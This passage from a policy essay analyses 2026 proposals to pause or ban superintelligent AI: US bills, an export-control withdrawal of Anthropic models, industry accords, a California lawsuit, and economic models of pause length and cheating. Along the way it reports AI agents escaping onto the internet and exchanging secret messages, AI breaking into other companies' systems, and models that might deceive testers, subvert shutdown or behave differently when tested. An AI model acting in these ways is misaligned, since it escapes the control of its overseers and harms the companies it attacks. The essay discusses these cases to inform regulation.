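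After the pause, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing a system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also need final approval before releasing it to the public. An advisory board of scientists would help the department write the rules. These requirements would put the burden of proof on the developer, much like the licensing system Max Tegmark described when he defended the 2025 statement.

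### Prison terms and agreements abroad

People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty".

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. Developers know that training can produce abilities they didn't plan. An engineer might therefore be prosecuted if a large training run unintentionally produces a model that deceives its testers.

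Supporters could reply that an engineer who can't predict what a training run will produce shouldn't start it. A licensing agency could reasonably apply that rule to a company, but it would be harsh to prosecute individuals under it when nobody in the field can make such predictions reliably.

The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors list export controls and coordination with allies as other tools. The domestic ban would not depend on these efforts. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

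### The sponsors' case

One of the two main arguments in Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is that companies are already losing control of their systems. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet during the summer and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their AI had broken into other companies' systems.

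The sponsors' other argument is that the companies once promised to stop in such circumstances. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a system outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in July, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Casar told reporters that leaving companies to act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

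Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Their endorsement is stronger evidence than a signature on the July employees' statement, because this bill could shut down their employers' main projects.

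The incidents are a good argument for outside control and perhaps for a pause, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban. We can't infer from OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in 2026 whether researchers will know how to control much stronger systems in 2050. Congress could repeal the ban if researchers learned how, but the bill sets no standard for them to meet.

### Lost benefits, China and the word "permanent"

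The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours fewer restrictions on technology, opposed the bill in a statement the day it was announced. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, called many of the worst risks speculative and wanted safety research to continue alongside work on stronger models.

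When Castro criticized a "sweeping ban on future advances", the sponsors had announced a permanent ban on superintelligence and on systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and a temporary pause on other advanced systems. The final text fits his description better because it also bans systems that can automate AI research, many of which are useful. His point about speculation is weaker because AI agents have already attacked real companies, though extinction remains a forecast.

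Castro also argued that China would keep developing advanced AI and gain a decisive lead, while the risks would remain. This is probably the strongest objection to the bill. Scher and colleagues estimated the American lead at about six months, and it would soon disappear under a ban with no end date. But Castro goes too far in claiming that an American ban would do nothing about the risks. It would stop the companies with the strongest models, and Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances.

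People who worry about AI have made similar objections. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

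The bill avoids Dean Ball's main objection to the 2025 statement. Its ban has no condition for being lifted, so governments have no reason to build superintelligence themselves to test it. His complaint that nobody can define superintelligence in a way that wouldn't also ban useful things applies fully to the bill.

Fortune says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Trump also opposes it in principle. He told the United Nations that whoever wins the AI race wins, and that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

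### Narrower bans on self-improving AI

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. If the rate doubled, the use of AI alone had raised it by more than 50%.

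A narrower bill would leave most uses of AI alone and target recursive self-improvement, the process that people fear could make AI progress uncontrollable, but it would still need to define that term. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

Any definition of automated AI research has to draw a line between an engineer who accepts code from Claude and a model that designs its successor with no human help. Anthropic was already between those points in 2026. A ban on AI that writes any code for other AI would stop ordinary programming at every AI company, while a ban on fully automated research might not apply until the dangerous acceleration had begun. Legislators could instead limit how soon a company uses each new model for research, which is easier to define and much easier for an embedded evaluator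 to check.

Representative Ro Khanna of California has planned a separate bill on the same subject. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *Civilizational extinction risk*. Because the ban would end once those safeguards exist, it is closer to a pause than to the permanent ban in the Sanders bill. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain also has a bill, aimed at superintelligence in general.

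### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used existing export control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order and the wider system around it.

Export controls let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign countries and people. The Commerce Department's powers come mainly from a 2018 law that Congress passed to protect national security and foreign policy. The order therefore had to be based on national security or foreign policy. Officials could not have used this law merely because a model might harm its American users.

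The export order concerned foreign access, but it worked as a complete ban on public use because Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, including Americans. That was probably because Anthropic serves customers around the world through the internet and can't readily establish every user's nationality.

It also contradicted the administration's stated policy. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and had said that it did not require licensing. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and a company would find it hard to refuse a request from an agency that can take its product off the market. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

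It is hard to judge whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell what Anthropic would have to show to avoid another order, or whether officials accepted a poor answer to a safety question. A company that hasn't seen the questions also can't prepare good answers to them.

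The commercial damage seems to have been limited, though revenue might have grown faster without the order. The withdrawal covered the last 19 days of the second quarter, about a fifth of it. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144% that quarter over the previous one, and by about 47% in the following quarter.

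The episode is good evidence that a government can switch off a released model within days if the company runs it on servers the government can reach. It contradicts the claim that commercial AI has become too important for anyone to interrupt. The same order would have done little to stop the use of a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

The order is very weak evidence about a pause in development, because Anthropic kept its older models and its chips and could still train new systems. The withdrawn models were also unavailable for only nineteen days, about a tenth of the estimated six-month American lead. Rivals had little time to catch up, investors had no reason to leave, and researchers could hardly have finished a serious safety study.

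The order tested only the easiest part of a pause, switching off two known products at a cooperative American company. It applied to one company, so it didn't test whether rivals would stop together or whether inspectors could catch a secret training run.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House announced two deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

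The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This may be reasonable, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. But until the standards exist, auditors have no shared benchmark for failing a company, and each company could choose a firm that suits it.

Neither deadline requires a company to stop training or to withhold a model. The accord could still make a later pause easier to enforce, because safety teams and auditors would help establish what is happening inside each company. It also includes Nvidia, whose sales records are one of the best ways to find chips.

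The accord is much weaker than the Sanders bill, but the companies have accepted it. Voluntary promises in this industry have often failed under commercial pressure. The January standards will be more informative than the signatures, particularly if they specify what an auditor may publish and what happens to a company that fails.

### Asking a California court for a halt

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

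The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The main one, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business acts. It lets a judge order a company to stop a practice or return money, but it doesn't provide for ordinary damages. This makes the law useful to plaintiffs who want to prevent a disaster rather than collect compensation after one.

The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. They argue that a business acts unfairly if it exposes the public to a danger that it admits and can't control. Executives who have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more will find it awkward to claim in court that the danger isn't real. Unfortunately, company lawyers could respond by telling executives to stop giving such estimates.

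California courts have used several tests of unfairness. Under one of them, a judge weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness and the company's reasons for it. A judge applying that test would have to decide much the same question as anyone considering a pause, which is whether the reduction in risk is worth the lost benefits. The judge would have to rely on evidence from two opposing sides, without a staff of AI specialists.

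Several obstacles stand in the way:

- **Standing:** since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this rule by showing that it diverted resources to fight the practice.
- **Burden of proof:** the plaintiffs have to prove their case, so they lose if the evidence about catastrophe is inconclusive.
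- **Wording:** an order has to be clear enough for the companies to know what would break it, so the judge would need a workable definition of the most advanced models.
- **Reach:** an order would bind the five defendants. Other American companies and Chinese developers could continue.

The burden of proof may be the most serious of these obstacles, because the argument from unanswered safety questions works only if missing evidence counts against the developer. The plaintiffs could get around this by persuading the judge that building such systems without evidence of safety is itself the unfair practice. They would then have to prove only that the evidence is missing, which the companies have partly admitted.

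Even a lawsuit that fails could produce useful information. If it gets past the companies' first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. It would be harder for them to give vague answers under oath than in response to a campaign group's survey.

### The UN and Paris calls

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Companies may keep developing stronger models while governments negotiate, so the proposal isn't a pause. If negotiations took the full year, they would finish in November 2027, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Dario Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could spread across the internet.

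Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but they didn't agree to a pause either. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

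Shared alerts would still be useful, because a rival that quickly learns about an escape can check its own agents for the same behaviour. But a company can only report what it has noticed, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents had done.

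## Calculating whether a pause lowers risk and how long it can last

Governments negotiating the global framework that Guterres called for might have to decide how long a pause should last. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate this, and their answers range from launching advanced AI immediately to waiting for centuries. They disagree mostly because they start from different guesses about the danger and count different people's interests.

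The economist Li Gan made the most detailed attempt for a pause between two rival countries, in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

### Having a dangerous model and training a stronger one

Gan follows AI through a "takeoff period". It starts when an AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. In each month there is some chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI. Gan calls that chance the hazard, λ:

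λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

*F* is the capability of the best AI, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is how fast *F* rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

- **State hazard, h(F):** the danger of having an AI this capable at all. It continues for every month that the AI is in use.
- **Step hazard, k(F) × dF/dt:** the danger of training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet.

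A pause in training sets dF/dt to zero, which immediately removes the step hazard. The state hazard remains because the existing AI is still running, and it falls only as researchers add to *S*. Slowing down without stopping adds months of state hazard and doesn't by itself reduce the total step hazard, since AI capabilities still rise by the same amount. Slowing down therefore lowers risk only through safety research.

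A year of safety research at the normal level of spending adds about 1.03 to *S*. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, the hazard at every later level of capability falls to 36% of what it would have been. Suppose the hazard is 4% a month, half from each source. A pause cuts it to 2% immediately and to about 0.7% after a year. If training then resumes at the old speed, the hazard is about 1.4% instead of 4%.

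### The risk figures are assumptions

Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, and about 40% if companies have to make safety cases and the government caps the risk. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and uses them as scenario inputs, without presenting them as estimates.

The 1.03 also comes from an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The calculation therefore isn't evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. It is more useful for working out what else would be true if the assumptions were right.

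For example, it can show when a pause helps most. The monthly hazards add up to a total *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. The table uses Gan's numbers to compare 12-month pauses that start at different points. It assumes that safety spending stays normal and that stored-up compute doesn't speed up progress afterwards.

| Pause begins | Hazard before it | Hazard during it | Hazard after it | Chance of catastrophe |
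|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | | | | 75% |
| At the start | 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 40% |
| Halfway up the capability scale (month 15) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 67% |
| Three-quarters of the way up (month 17) | 0.73 | 1.37 | 0.23 | 90% |

On these numbers, a late pause is worse than no pause because a very dangerous AI keeps running for an extra year. AI Impacts and Amodei expected a late pause to help most. The disagreement comes from two assumptions that could easily be wrong.

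Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every point on the scale. If it were about four times as productive at the halfway point, because researchers had better systems to study, pausing there would also bring the risk down to 40%. Gan also assumes that people keep using the strongest AI during the pause. A late pause that switched it off, or kept it properly isolated, would remove much of the state hazard too. So the later a pause starts, the more it matters that it covers the use of existing systems as well as training.

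### One country stops alone

In Gan's model, a rival six months behind a leader that stops needs 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81% of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader. The rival slows as it gets closer because there is less left to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's speed before it stopped. The six and 12 months are again judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% comes from fitting Gan's equations to them.

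If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leading country pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29%. If it pauses but gives that compute to customers, the chance is 71%, so most of the benefit comes from the safety research done during the pause.

The 29% depends on the very generous assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff period makes the other country's AI harmless too. If the rival's AI stays dangerous until the rival also finishes, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

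Some milder rules increase the risk. A cap on monthly risk in the leading country raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that makes its companies use older models for research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, so the rival catches up and two very dangerous programmes run at the same time. This should concern supporters of waiting periods such as the AI Futures Project's nine months, at least where a rival is close and under no restrictions. Fixed shares of compute work better, with a worldwide risk of 41% when 5% goes to capabilities research and 25% to safety.

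### Why an agreement has a time limit

If both countries pause and do safety research, neither loses ground by complying. On the same generous assumption about the winner, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27% risk, 24 months leaves 7% and 36 months leaves 2.3%. But either country could secretly resume training, and this gets easier with time. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause (the compute overhang), so a secret project that starts later runs faster.

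| Months into the pause | Months the rival needs to overtake secretly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The other country has to discover the project and restart its own programme before then. To calculate when cheating is no longer worthwhile, Gan gives each outcome a value in invented units. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely response, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country is caught cheating in time, the result is an open race.

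A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because the expected payoff from cheating (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0) is then about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. More monitoring raises that chance, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed price, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of catching a cheater within about 6.9 months. After month 18.9, the rival can catch up in less time than that, so the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

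If the agreement also requires the rival to match the leader's safety research, compliance becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds until month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the planned pause lasts only 36 months, so a country that cheats after that no longer has time to overtake the other before training legally resumes. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. A two-month delay in restarting training after cheating is discovered lowers the original limit from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

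These dates show how long governments have a reason to comply, but they don't measure how safe a pause is against cheating. With a 32% chance of discovery, a secret project would go undetected 68% of the time. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for at the assumed price.

The dates also depend heavily on the assumed risks, so they are much less certain than their decimals suggest. Month 18.9 comes from assuming that governments see a 10% risk of catastrophe if both comply and 40% if both race. Gan also tried the risks from the takeoff scenario, where a race from the start is 80% likely to end in catastrophe. Cooperation then holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the rival cheating, so the rival can cheat without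 setting off a race. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation ends almost immediately, because the benefit of avoiding a race is too small to justify the monitoring.

Gan also assumes that a secret project succeeds once it overtakes the frozen leader, which may make agreements look too fragile. In the same simulation, even if a rival cheats throughout a 36-month pause, the leader restarts and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. The rival therefore gains nothing by cheating if only finishing first matters.

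### Could a pause last five years?

Plan A's five-year pause would last far longer than any of Gan's dates allow. If Gan's equations are extended that far, a secret project would need only about two months to overtake at month 48, and about one month by month 60. Inspectors would have to find it within weeks, and the other country would have to restart almost immediately.

Plan A would also narrow the capability gap between the two countries, since they would raise the ceiling on capabilities jointly and publish most research. A narrower gap makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Between countries with equal capability and compute, cooperation holds until month 12.4 if winning takes a 12-month lead. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation never starts at the original monitoring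 price.

The pause has a time limit only because compute grows, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. If compute stopped growing, the time needed to overtake wouldn't shrink. By the same equations, the pause in the main example could last five years if compute doubled about every 17 months. For a pause this long, controlling chip production therefore looks more promising than relying on ever-faster inspections. Under Plan A, governments would have to use their control over new chips to limit the total as well as to track where the chips go, or else schedule an earlier restart.

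### People alive now and people in the future

Gan takes the value of avoiding a catastrophe as given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a delay costs the people who wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he supposes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now beats never launching it when

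(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best length for a delay. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk enough to make up for that year's deaths. The table gives some of his results for the case where future years of life count as much as present ones.

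| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

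Bostrom's calculation overstates the harm of waiting because it gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most are young enough to have decades left, so fewer than a third as many people would die during a short delay as he assumes. With realistic death rates in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about ten years. With an initial risk of 5%, launching immediately is still best.

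Even people alive today have different interests in how long a pause lasts. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die during a delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the best delay.

Counting future generations can change the answer completely, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would weigh the benefits of a delay against the risk of extinction from other causes, rather than against ordinary deaths. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a delay is worthwhile as long as each year of research cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed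 risks this way and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could still be rational for humanity.

Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI is available, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent under present circumstances, but the label fits only the part about moving quickly to AGI.

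### How much risk are the benefits worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes them much richer but might kill everyone. He supposes that the AI raises living standards by 10% a year, and estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% yearly risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so people should stop using the AI immediately.

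At a 1% risk of extinction a year, the right time to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would have a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, which many economists find more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Doubling the annual risk to 2% changes the first answer from 40 years to none. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

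Medical benefits make people willing to accept much more risk. In another version, where extra money loses value at the faster rate as people get richer, they accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 5% for 10% growth. If AI also halves the death rate, they accept up to 29%. Extra years of life remain valuable even to people who are too rich for more money to matter much.

Jones also finds that giving future years more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. It falls from 7% to 3% for an AI that brings unlimited wealth, but rises from 30% to 91% if the same AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too.

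That result is a poor argument against a temporary pause. Jones compares using AI with never using it, but later generations would still get the longer lives after a pause. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, but leaves this out of his calculations. Houlden added such pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a coding error, and the new results include cases in which some pause is better than none.

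### How quickly safety research pays off

A regulator might promise both to keep the risk below a limit and to keep any delay short enough to stay ahead of a rival. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much keeping both promises depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In its example, the final AI would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers must halve the hazard almost six times. If a company devotes all its compute to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If the whole takeoff may last at most 30 months, the regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

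If safety research is productive enough, Gan suggests doing it first. A company could put all its compute into safety and follow its original development path later. After a year its compute has quadrupled, so that path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and much of the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the risk is 8% instead of 75%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

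Bostrom prefers a pause after AGI exists, because he expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system. He supposes that they cut the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, then 5% a year. If the risk is 20% when AGI arrives, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the two faster periods do. But his calculation leaves out the risk that the AI escapes while researchers study it. In Gan's scenario, late pauses do so much harm because of that risk. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment, so the assumption that AGI would stay contained may not hold.

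He also models a pause that ends based on the results of safety tests. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because people launch early when the tests go well. In every scenario he tried, the expected outcome is better than with a fixed date. This supports ending a pause based on evidence, provided that the AI doesn't behave differently during tests and that officials act on the results.

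Time can also help people find out how dangerous AI is, even if nobody makes it safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and that if it will, the disaster has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 27%. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, because some of them won't be able to go back, and speed up as people become more confident that it is safe.

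If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because an irreversible mistake does more damage and a short delay loses little of a very large future benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear some of the damage. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, they can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough.

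This is a better argument for a gradual rollout than for a halt in training, since the technology keeps improving while industries wait to adopt it. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. If they learn mainly by building and using AI, they learn less during a long pause. The argument applies only to disasters that leave enough people alive to change course.
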